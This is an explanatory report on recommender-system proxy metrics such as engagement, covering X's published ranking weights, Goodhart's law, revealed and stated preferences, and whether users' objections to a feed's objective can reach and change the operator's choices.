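# Whether users can correct a system that optimises a metric they reject

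## What a proxy metric is and what it would mean for users to correct one

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees on a social network, video site, news app or music service. Its operator, the company or body that runs it and sets its goals, may want those choices to be good for the user, but software cannot measure that directly. Operators therefore have the system optimise a proxy metric, a measurable quantity meant to stand in for something harder to measure, called the target. Most proxy metrics on large platforms come from engagement, the recorded activity of users, such as minutes watched, likes, comments and return visits.

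People who build these systems know that metric and target differ. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) is a synthesis whose contributors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify. It defines engagement as behaviour in the normal course of use that is "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. It adds that most metrics are only proxies for what people care about, and that a metric changes its meaning once people base decisions on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

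Suppose a user says, "More time on the app is not success for me." She rejects the standard by which the app picks all its videos, rather than any particular video. Her own standard is what she would, on reflection, count as the system doing well. The app lets her like, hide, mute and report, but gives her no way to state this objection. Whether she can still contest, escape or change the operator's standard depends on where in the system that standard is located.

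### How a feed gets its order

On 13 August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the production code of its "For You" feed and the numbers it uses to rank posts, which gives an unusually open view of a working feed. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) describes the release for the Russian trade press, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through of the code, adds detail. The procedure has five steps.

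1. **Gather candidates.** One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others search the rest of the network for posts that resemble her interests. Filters throw out duplicates, posts she has already seen and authors she has blocked. A few thousand posts remain.
2. **Predict each action.** For every candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author, press "Not interested" or report it. X's model makes about sixty such predictions, including how many seconds she will spend looking.
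3. **Multiply by weights.** Each prediction has a weight, a fixed number that makes the action count for more or less.
4. **Add.** The products sum to a single score for that post and that user.
5. **Sort.** The highest scores go to the top. X then makes some adjustments (a post from an account she does not follow keeps only 75% of its score, for instance) and 35 posts reach her feed.

Steps two to four fit in one line:

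score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that this user takes the first action on this post, w₁ is the weight on that action, and so on through the list. The actions and their weights define the objective, the quantity that the ranking maximises. The weights are X's own, but the form of the calculation is common. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined an earlier release and found the kind of engagement-prediction design that most major platforms use.

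The weights in the August release multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports the post has already received. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5 and a predicted report a weight of −234, and readers soon spread the mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction to the code the next day, as Antipov recounts. Reports are, on average, more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a very large weight they would never affect a score. For illustration, a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025 to a score, and a report chance one thousandth as large subtracts about 0.012.

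### Two posts and one user

This illustrative example is far simpler than any real feed. The formula counts only two actions, with a weight of 1 on likes and 5 on comments. The two candidates for the top place in one user's feed are a useful guide and a post written to provoke.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful guide | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 |
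| Provoking post | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.34 |

The provoking post ranks first, with more than twice the score. The user would rather never see it.

The system is working as designed, and both predictions may be accurate, including that she is more likely to comment on the provocation, perhaps to say how bad it is. Better prediction would therefore not help her. The weight on comments decides the order. If it were below 1.2, the guide would come first, even with the same predictions. X's August weights, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, widen the gap, giving the guide 0.10 and the provocation 0.32.

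Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls this pattern functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises and the human goals its predictions should serve. Lerman asks researchers to distinguish three things that are conflated in platform data: what people do, what they want (which may differ between impulse and reflection), and what they value. The formula has terms only for what people do, so it counts a user's comment the same way whatever she thought of the post.

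There is evidence that real feeds behave like the example. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues. Participants filled in a questionnaire that placed them on a standard scale of 19 basic human values. The researchers then used the same scale to rate the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which shows accounts the person has chosen, and in their algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the user's stated values than if they matched them. Users also engaged more with content they disagreed with, which a heavy weight on replies would pick up.

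The study does not fully match the two-post example, however, because a questionnaire about values does not measure whether someone wants to see a given post, and plenty of people read their opponents on purpose. The participants were also Americans willing to install a browser extension that recorded their feeds, according to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. The study does establish that engagement and stated values diverge measurably on a feed that many people use every day.

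### Who can change what

It is common to say that "the algorithm" wants people to stay online. The phrase hides three parties with very different powers.

The ranking software updates its predictions from new behaviour. If the user stops commenting on provocations, the estimated 0.06 will fall. In a design like X's, though, these updates don't change the weights.

The operator sets the weights and decides which actions the model predicts, which buttons the app offers and what evidence counts in favour of a change. Stray and colleagues observe that the people who define the metrics have considerable influence over what a recommender does. The operator can use that influence often. Narayanan noted in his analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter stored its formula apart from the code because it needed frequent adjustment. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, follows each new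 release of X's code and lists five successive weights for a predicted "Not interested": −43.2 in August 2026, then −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72 by some time after 24 November. These figures are one observer's reading, made with the help of an AI model, and should be treated with some caution. The penalty grew over this period but shrank relative to the weight on a like, which rose from 0.5 to 0.708. A predicted "Not interested" therefore offset about 86 equally probable likes in August and about 79 at the end (an illustrative calculation from the published figures). A user who pressed the button all autumn could not have noticed either change.

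The user controls her own behaviour, the settings the operator gives her, and whether she stays. She can know more about the system now that X has published the code. In the August configuration, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, so a predicted minute is worth nearly half as much as a like predicted with certainty. She can read that number, which is about as close as one can come to the thing she objects to, but she cannot edit it.

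Operators do sometimes change course in a direction users would welcome. When the Stanford study came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that its finding was out of date. In a post that Engadget reproduces, he wrote that the company had known that angry replies led people to see more of the same, and that a month earlier it had given predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts. The change in the published code is smaller. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 when the author and the viewer follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. Bier said the change cut rage bait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's reporter did not see this in their own feed, and outsiders cannot check either claim. Even if Bier is right, he describes an operator that diagnosed a problem and repaired it on its own terms. In this report,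 a correction is a change in the objective, or in its hold on the user, that the user's objection brought about, so the change he describes would not count as one.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) describes how an operator might choose better weights on users' behalf. The method estimates how faithfully each behaviour reflects value to the user and how noisy the model's prediction of that behaviour is, since even an informative signal should get less weight if the model predicts it badly. This could well improve a feed. But somebody must first decide what counts as value, and our user objects to who made that decision and how.

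### Exit and voice

The usual terms for a user's options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can complain and propose changes in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. When people exit, managers can see from the lost custom that something is wrong, but they have to guess what. Voice can include the reason, but it takes effort and depends on someone listening. Loyalty makes people less willing to leave, which can give voice time to work. For a user of a feed, exit may mean closing the account or only switching off the personalised ranking, and voice ranges from pressing a button to joining an organised campaign.

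### Four conditions for a correction

Users can leave a system without changing it for those who remain, or complain for years without anyone reading their complaints, so neither leaving nor complaining amounts to correcting it. The rest of this report uses its own test, under which an objection counts as a correction only if it meets four conditions.

**It can be expressed.** The user needs some way to state the standard she rejects or the one she prefers. Pressing "Not interested" registers a dislike of one post, and perhaps of posts like it. Surveys come closer, such as the one Stray and colleagues mention, in which Facebook asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time". But such questions go to a very small fraction of users, and the operator writes them. Letting users state a standard directly is technically possible, but a commercial operator would have to decide to offer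 it. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes experimental feeds in which users set their own weights on values that posts express, such as those in the Stanford questionnaire. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from the engagement-driven originals.

To correct a proxy metric, a user's objection has to reach whoever can change the objective, which in a system like X's means the people who control the weights. An objection that only shifts the model's predictions about one user does not reach them, even if her feed improves for a while.

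**The objection is given weight.** Someone with the power to act has to treat the objection as a reason to act. The objector need not get their way, since other users may be happy with long sessions and a single set of weights cannot suit everyone. The operator could meet the condition by changing the objective for all users, or by reducing its influence on those who object. The operator fails the condition if no number of such objections could ever change anything.

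**The correction is judged by something other than the disputed metric.** A failure to meet this condition is easy to overlook because it looks like careful engineering. Stray and colleagues write that teams usually test a product change on a small group of users, and often require that it not lower other metrics by more than a specified amount. Suppose the operator takes our user's objection seriously and tests a feed that shows the useful guide in place of the provoking post. By the illustrative figures above, the score per post shown drops from 0.34 to 0.15, a fall of 56%. Any ordinary limit on lost engagement would rule the change out. The operator would then be using engagement to reject the user's objection that engagement is the wrong measure of success.

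## Three objections to a metric: bad measure, wrong goal, no right to choose

A user who says "More time on the app is not success for me" could be making any of three objections, and an operator who addresses one may leave the others unanswered.

She may mean that minutes watched is a bad measure. The operator says it wants people to end an evening on the app glad they opened it. She wants that too, but she often watches for two hours and regrets it. Evidence could show whether she is right, and a better metric would end the dispute.

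A user who objects to a metric may mean that the operator has the wrong goal. Suppose the operator could measure enjoyment perfectly, and she does enjoy her evenings watching videos on the app. But she installed it to learn the guitar, and would count it a success if she were playing instead of watching. A better measure of enjoyment wouldn't address her objection, so the operator would have to adopt a different goal or persuade her that enjoyment is good enough.

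A user may also object that the operator has no right to choose the metric alone. She could object even if she likes the metric, just as a tenant can object when her landlord repaints her flat in her favourite colour without asking. To answer her, the operator would have to give her a share in the decision or a good argument that it may decide without her.

Treating the three objections as one tends to favour the operator. A company can sincerely spend years improving its surveys and models, yet answer only the objection that the metric is a bad measure.

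### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the more familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is the number people aim for, whereas elsewhere in this discussion the word means the thing the number should stand for. On a video app, minutes watched might track satisfaction quite well as long as nobody ranks videos by them.

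*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. The feed examples below are illustrative.

The regressional variant occurs whenever a metric is inexact. The metric can be written as M = G + noise, where M is what the operator measures and G is what it wants. Videos with a very high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have noise that raised their score. The longest-watched videos, for example, will include some excellent ones and some that people leave playing while they cook. If G and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a video that scores 4 points above average on M is, on average, only 2 points above average on G. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount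 for an unreliable score. But discounting every video by the same factor leaves the order of the feed unchanged, so the method helps only where the operator knows that some scores are noisier than others.

The harm the noise does depends on how common extreme errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same equation and finds only a very weak effect when the noise follows a bell curve. If the noise instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous merits, and among the highest scores a higher M goes with a lower G. Viewing time could plausibly contain such errors, since a video that someone falls asleep to can record eight hours.

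The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes the system outside the range where anyone has checked the metric. Suppose that among people who watch between ten and forty minutes a day, those who watch more are more satisfied. An operator that relies on this to push viewing towards three hours is extrapolating, and the relation may reverse before viewing gets that high. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp.

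In the causal variant, the operator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and what viewers want. Without autoplay, someone who watches for an hour has repeatedly chosen to watch another video. Once the operator switches autoplay on, the hour can pass without any such choice, so the same watch time is weaker evidence of what the viewer wanted.

The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. Creators who learn that the ranking favours comments can put a deliberate mistake in every video so that viewers comment to correct it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

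In all four cases the operator is failing at something it wants to do, so a user's complaint on these grounds is useful to it. Depending on the case, the operator can discount noisy scores, stop pushing a metric beyond the range it has checked, test whether a change that raises the metric also raises satisfaction, or revise the weights when creators learn to exploit them. Most of these remedies require a way to observe the target independently of the metric.

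### What happens to the things left out

A metric can also omit something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is better. The system's objective includes only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so past some point the system cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. The system keeps raising its objective as far as it can.

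In one example, the designer of a feed cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. This limit represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designer puts these two in the objective. Diversity and well-being start high because the feed begins in chronological or random order.

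The table follows one path through this example. The starting values are illustrative, as is the assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Objective at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

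Optimisation increases total value at first. Past the best point, each further gain in the objective reduces total value. The last step has the worst trade-off, with the objective rising by 0.14 and total value falling by 1.86. An operator who looks only at the objective sees improvement in every row.

The general result needs two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring total value down to a given low level. Optimising a fixed, incomplete objective then eventually brings total value down to that level, whichever attributes the designer chose and whichever optimisation method the system uses.

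Real feeds break several of these assumptions. Operators revise their weights, as X does, and users may quit long before their well-being reaches its floor. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning about which way well-being will move than as a forecast. It also defines success by the values of a single "human", who in the feed example is the designer. A designer who doesn't care about community well-being loses nothing when it disappears. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the question of how to combine several people's preferences to future work.

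Two remedies provably work in the model. If the system holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in the objective is a real gain, but this means protecting a long and mostly unknown list of things. Alternatively, the human can keep watch and regularly replace the objective with one built on the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe choice is to switch the system off at once.

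A user who rejects a metric is asking for something close to regular replacement of the objective. In the model, the same person notices the loss and rewrites the objective. On a feed, the user notices the loss, but the operator rewrites the objective.

### What people do and what they say they want

Operators learn what users want mostly from what users do. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and those that people report when asked "stated". The objection that engagement is a bad measure of what users want depends largely on whether the two sometimes differ.

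Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with the most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The study took place in February 2023 with 806 American adults who said they followed at least 50 accounts and used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, hiding them while it did so. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They did not alter anyone's feed, so the study audits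 what the ranking selects and cannot show the effects of using it for months.

The audit reports its results in standard deviations, which compare a difference with the normal spread of answers. Participants wanted the tweets from the engagement ranking slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Those political tweets were also angrier, by 0.75, and across all topics the tweets it selected showed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's internal tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. People's behaviour therefore favours the engagement ranking, while their stated preferences favour it only very slightly overall and go against it on politics.

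These results are more modest than critics of engagement might expect, and they come from a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users. They also concern single tweets, and a person could approve of all twenty and still regret the time they spent on the app. The audit therefore does not test the complaint that time on the app is the wrong measure.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users described earlier, shows in more detail which behaviour is misleading about people's values. The researchers ranked each person's stated values and correlated the ranking with the values expressed in posts, on a scale from −1 to 1. Posts from accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well (0.30), while the values X's algorithm amplified ran slightly against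 them (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies matched them poorly, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, yet X is known to have weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

It would therefore be a mistake to treat all engagement as contrary to people's values. Much of the problem may come from giving the most weight to behaviour that often expresses disagreement. The evidence for this is thin, since it rests on 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the causal explanation.

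People sometimes keep doing things they do not want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of crisps without meaning to, and the host takes this as a sign that she wants more and refills it. The same inference would be correct if the bowl had held salad.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two systems. System 1 is impulsive. If an item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next item without deciding whether to stay. Otherwise system 2, which is deliberative, makes that decision. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still has something to gain from the visit. Once it has nothing more to gain, every further item uses up time that the user could spend elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's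 preferences as the user's real ones.

Suppose, for example, that q is 0.9, so a visit contains on average ten items that benefit the user. Each is worth 1.5 units to her and takes time worth 1 unit, for a net gain of 0.5. After those items, she stays until one fails to appeal to system 1, and she loses 1 unit on each extra item.

| Chance of moving on automatically (p) | Extra items | Items per visit | Net benefit of a visit |
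|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

As the operator makes the content more compulsive, the user's visits get longer and benefit her less. In the last row, opening the app would leave her worse off, and because she can foresee this using system 2, she stops coming. A platform in this position would see engagement rise steadily before a heavy user deleted her account.

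If p stays at 0.5 and q rises to 0.95 because the content has more to offer, a visit lasts 21 items and brings a benefit of 9. Sessions have grown longer in both cases, so the operator cannot tell from their length alone whether users are benefiting more or just finding it harder to stop. The operator in this model already cares only about its users' welfare, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem while the operator still treated what users do as what they prefer. Lerman argues that impulsive behaviour is likely to dominate real data because fast reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike across people, which makes them easier to predict.

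### A good measure of the wrong thing

*The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022), an article on recommender systems and European Union law, questions the assumption made so far that operator and user want the same outcome. It accepts that no proxy will be identical with what it stands for, and that operators can choose better ones. But which proxy is better depends on whether a recommendation should be relevant to the person who receives it, the advertiser who pays for it, or the platform that profits from it.

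When the operator and the user disagree about the goal, improving the measurement can make matters worse for the user. Suppose the operator's real goal is for people to come back every day, while the guitar student wants to need the app less each month. If the metric is crude, some of the videos she sees will happen to teach her well, but a system with a perfect measure of what brings her back would drop any lesson that lets her stop needing the app.

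Surveys do not resolve a disagreement about the goal, because whoever writes the questions has already decided what success is. "Did you enjoy this video?" is a good question if the operator aims at enjoyment. To answer an objection to the goal, the operator has to change the goal or defend it on grounds other than how well the system achieves it. For example, a public broadcaster could say that it owes its audience news they did not ask for, and a user might accept that while still wishing for more comedy.

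### When people take the metric as their own goal

Some users stop objecting to a metric because they have replaced their own standard with the operator's. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, in an article of that name and in his 2026 book *The Score*. He describes a person whose values are rich, subtle or still developing. She enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and that version takes over her reasoning about what to do. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count, or joins a social network to talk to people and ends up writing for likes.

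Nguyen argues that numbers attract people because they are clear, easy to compare, recognised by everyone else and ready-made. But an institution designs a metric to work for many people, while a person's own values need adjusting to her particular life, and someone who adopts the metric gives up that adjustment. *The Score* contrasts this with games, where players also pursue a score, but do so for the sake of an enjoyable struggle and can stop caring about it when the game ends.

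Value capture weakens the evidence on which a correction depends. A video maker who once wanted to explain chemistry clearly, and who now judges each video by its views, has no complaint about a ranking based on views. Her behaviour endorses the metric, and so will her answers to a survey, which means that asking people what they want is no protection here. An operator that counts objections will find fewer of them and may conclude that its objective has improved. (The video maker's goals have changed; a system can also change what its users like to watch, a problem that belongs with the operator's control over correction.)

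The idea of capture is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes a platform can declare its contented users captured and dismiss what they say. People also sometimes benefit from adopting a simple standard, such as a walker who begins by counting steps and comes to love walking. Telling capture from a welcome change of mind requires evidence from outside the scoring system. For the video maker, useful evidence includes what she said she wanted before she had an audience, whether she can still name something good that the view count misses, and how she sees things after some weeks away. Breaks are informative for ordinary users too. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. Nguyen's argument is philosophical, so it does not establish how common capture is among the users of any particular feed.

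### The argument for a say in the objective

A user who objects that the operator may not choose the metric alone needs an argument about authority, because accurate measurement and a good goal don't establish who may choose. Two works provide most of the parts of such an argument, which has four premises. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, covers AI systems in general. *A Right to Constructive Optimisation* covers the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for online platforms.

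1. Setting an objective means choosing between values that conflict, and no technical method can make that choice. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue that mathematics alone cannot settle what counts as safe or ethical behaviour in a system, and that people have to deliberate about it. Stray and colleagues give examples from feeds, such as free expression against safety, or one person's well-being against society's.
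2. On a very large platform this choice affects people as citizens as well as customers. *A Right to Constructive Optimisation* argues that such platforms perform a public function.
3. People have a claim to take part in deciding how a public function that affects them works. The paper draws here on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, and names self-determination and self-development as values that recommender systems should promote, under conditions that include political equality and publicity.
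4. Operators now set the objective alone, even when they ask users for opinions.

It follows that users have a claim to a say which operators are not honouring.

The most obvious challenge is to the second premise. A newspaper editor also chooses between conflicting values without giving readers a vote, and readers who dislike the result can buy another paper. A defender can reply that the argument covers only very large platforms, and that someone whose friends, customers or local news are all on one platform is in a different position from a newspaper reader. How different depends on how hard it is to leave, an empirical question whose answer varies between services. For a small music app with five close rivals, the premise looks false.

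A critic of the third premise can accept that people have a claim to good treatment but deny that they have a claim to participate. *A Right to Constructive Optimisation* itself describes a claim to ensure that platforms respect people's interests when they optimise, and a benevolent company could respect those interests without consulting anyone. X's reported boost to replies between friends, if it worked as described, would be an example. The appeal to self-determination is meant to answer this objection, since people who receive a good objective from someone else have not chosen it themselves. Readers who care mainly about results will find this less persuasive than readers who think being governed well is different from taking part in government. But even readers who care mainly about results have a reason to want participation, because an operator that consults nobody has fewer ways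 to discover that it is wrong about users' interests.

The argument also leaves open how much say users should have. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz call for channels through which the people affected can give feedback, and they treat deliberation as a goal of AI safety in its own right. But a company could build such channels and change nothing in response. The objection is answered only if users' views can sometimes change the outcome. The right to constructive optimisation is also still a proposal. The paper proposing it criticises the DSA's approach to recommender systems and offers the right as a standard for judging the law and a guide to interpreting it.

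### Which rejections deserve to count

Someone who accepts the whole argument may still doubt that an operator should act on a given rejection. The most common doubt is that users watch what they say they reject. Economists have long trusted choices over statements, and with good reason. People can state a preference without giving anything up, they tell researchers what they think researchers want to hear, and their stated wishes often fail to predict their behaviour. If an operator rebuilt its feed around the documentaries people say they want, it might find that nobody watches them.

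The reply can hold even if people don't always mean what they say. Watching a video is evidence that the user preferred it to whatever else was on offer at that moment. It is very little evidence that the user accepts the standard that selected the videos, because an app that only lets users act on single items gives them no way to accept or refuse that standard through their behaviour. Similarly, a guest who eats the crisps may not want the host to keep refilling the bowl. A user can also think that the app is worth having and that its objective is wrong, as people do with employers and governments.

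Still, a user's rejection of a metric deserves more trust if she repeats it weeks later, if she makes it when she is not scrolling, and if she would accept a drawback for it, such as a duller feed. These checks are demanding but fair, because they test whether the standard is really hers without relying on engagement. Current practice often does rely on engagement. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve user retention. That is good for users whose wishes happen to keep them on the app, but the guitar student is not one of them.

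Users also disagree with one another. Often this is no obstacle, since a user can reject minutes watched as the measure of her own evenings without affecting her neighbour's. The hard cases are shared choices, which arise because what the ranking favours shapes what people post. Epstein and colleagues found that the mismatch between stated values and amplified ones was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. A change that helped one group could well make the ranking worse for the other. Epstein and colleagues ask whether the algorithm should follow the designer's values, the average user's or each user's own.

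When users disagree in this way, none of them can claim that her objection alone should settle the matter. Nor does their disagreement entitle the operator to decide alone, because keeping the present weights also takes a side. An objector can demand that her view count in a procedure that the other users could also accept.

The remaining difficulty is that some users want things that harm other people. Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and hostility aimed at the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level, which shows that people's considered wishes can include contempt for their opponents.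 A variant that broke ties against hostile tweets avoided much of the problem, and a test with only twenty tweets to choose from cannot show what a full platform could do.

A user may be right to reject a metric even if the replacement he demands is unacceptable. A man who wants a feed full of abuse aimed at his neighbours may be right that watch time is a poor standard. His proposal still fails, because he has a say as someone subject to the objective, and his neighbours are subject to it too and have the same claim. Stray and colleagues include people who do not use a platform among those whose values matter in its design.

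Harm to oneself is harder to handle. Stray and colleagues describe a user the system can identify as having an eating disorder, who asks for dieting videos that research suggests are bad for people with such disorders. They ask whether the operator may, or even must, refuse. A refusal can be justified, but it has to rest on evidence of harm that the user, or someone acting for her, could examine and dispute. Otherwise an operator could dismiss any objection by claiming to know what is good for the user.

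## How a learning system interprets an objection to its goal

On most feeds, even a user with good reasons to reject a metric has to express her objection mainly through her behaviour. Ranking software records events, such as a comment, a skip or a closed app, and adjusts its predictions to fit them. It has no separate category for objections to its goal, so it can record an objection as ordinary behaviour and learn something false from it.

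### Objections that count as engagement

Take the useful guide and the provoking post again, with a weight of 1 on likes and 5 on comments. Our user loses patience and starts writing under provoking posts that nobody wants to see this. From her comments the software learns that she comments on such posts, and its estimate of the chance rises from 0.06 to 0.08. The provoking post's score rises too:

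1 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.08 = 0.44

The post she doesn't want scored 0.34 before she complained. The guide she wants still scores 0.15, so her complaint has widened the gap between them. It has also made the problem harder to fix, because the operator would now have to set the comment weight below about 0.86 to put the guide on top. Before, any weight below 1.2 would have worked.

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to their feeds, classifies that feedback partly by what the user intends. Explicit signals are deliberate statements, such as pressing "Not interested". Implicit signals are behaviour from which the system infers a preference. The study divides these into ordinary use, which includes commenting, and actions meant to shape the feed. A user may comment in order to protest, but a count of comments doesn't show that purpose.

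*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) defines an extreme case called an "engagement learner", a platform whose success equals the sum of the absolute values of all ratings. A rating of −5 therefore counts as much as one of +5, and a group that coordinates its ratings to change the feed can also raise the total.

Explicit signals work better. In an illustrative calculation with X's August weights, raising the predicted chance of a reply by 0.02 adds 0.10 to a post's score, and raising the predicted chance of "Not interested" by about 0.0023 cancels that gain. But people seldom press such buttons. Among 7,601 users of a video service in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), 60% reported at most one in every 1,000 videos they saw, and over 95% reported at most one in 100. The options took several taps to reach, and many users may have skipped what they disliked instead. *USM* (2024), a paper on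 using surveys to limit bad experiences with recommendations, adds that this shortage can skew the system's estimate of what people like, and that existing signals often fail to capture why somebody disliked a video. A user who presses such a button under a comedy clip might have heard the joke before, or might object to how the app picks everything.

Software that reads language could record users' reasons. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) proposes recommenders that take in statements such as "no jump scares" and separate absolute limits from mild dislikes, a distinction users can't convey by skipping. This would help someone who hates jump scares, because a jump scare is a feature of a film and a system can filter films by it. But the objection "stop choosing by how long I will watch" doesn't describe a film, so a system that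 turns every complaint into a filter on items can't represent it.

### An explanation with a probability of zero

In this hypothetical case, a system that reasons correctly fails in the same way. It has only two explanations for a user's behaviour, "prefers comedy" and "prefers sport", and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. One evening the user closes the app after a comedy clip because it is late. According to the system's model, a comedy fan would close the app at that point with probability 0.2 and a sport fan with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of closing the app under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

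- Prefers comedy: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25
- Prefers sport: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The system therefore shows the user more sport. Its calculation is correct, but its set of possible explanations doesn't include the true one, so it selects the one that best fits the evidence.

The list also leaves out "wants less of the feed", which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Nothing she does can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Suppose that the next evening she has had enough of the feed and closes the app after a sport clip, where the two likelihoods are swapped. The table compares the original system with one that initially gives "wants less of the feed" a probability of 0.10 and assigns a 0.9 probability to such a user closing the app after either kind of clip.

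| Explanation | At the start | After she closes on comedy | After she closes on sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two explanations** | | | |
| Prefers comedy | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Prefers sport | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Wants less of the feed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Three explanations** | | | |
| Prefers comedy | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Prefers sport | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Wants less of the feed | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

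After two evenings the original system is back at even odds, where it began, and it would return there every second night even if the user alternated like this for a year. In the other system, "wants less of the feed" is already the leading explanation. But that system wrongly counted a late night as evidence of discontent, and it would need another explanation, "is tired", to avoid this mistake.

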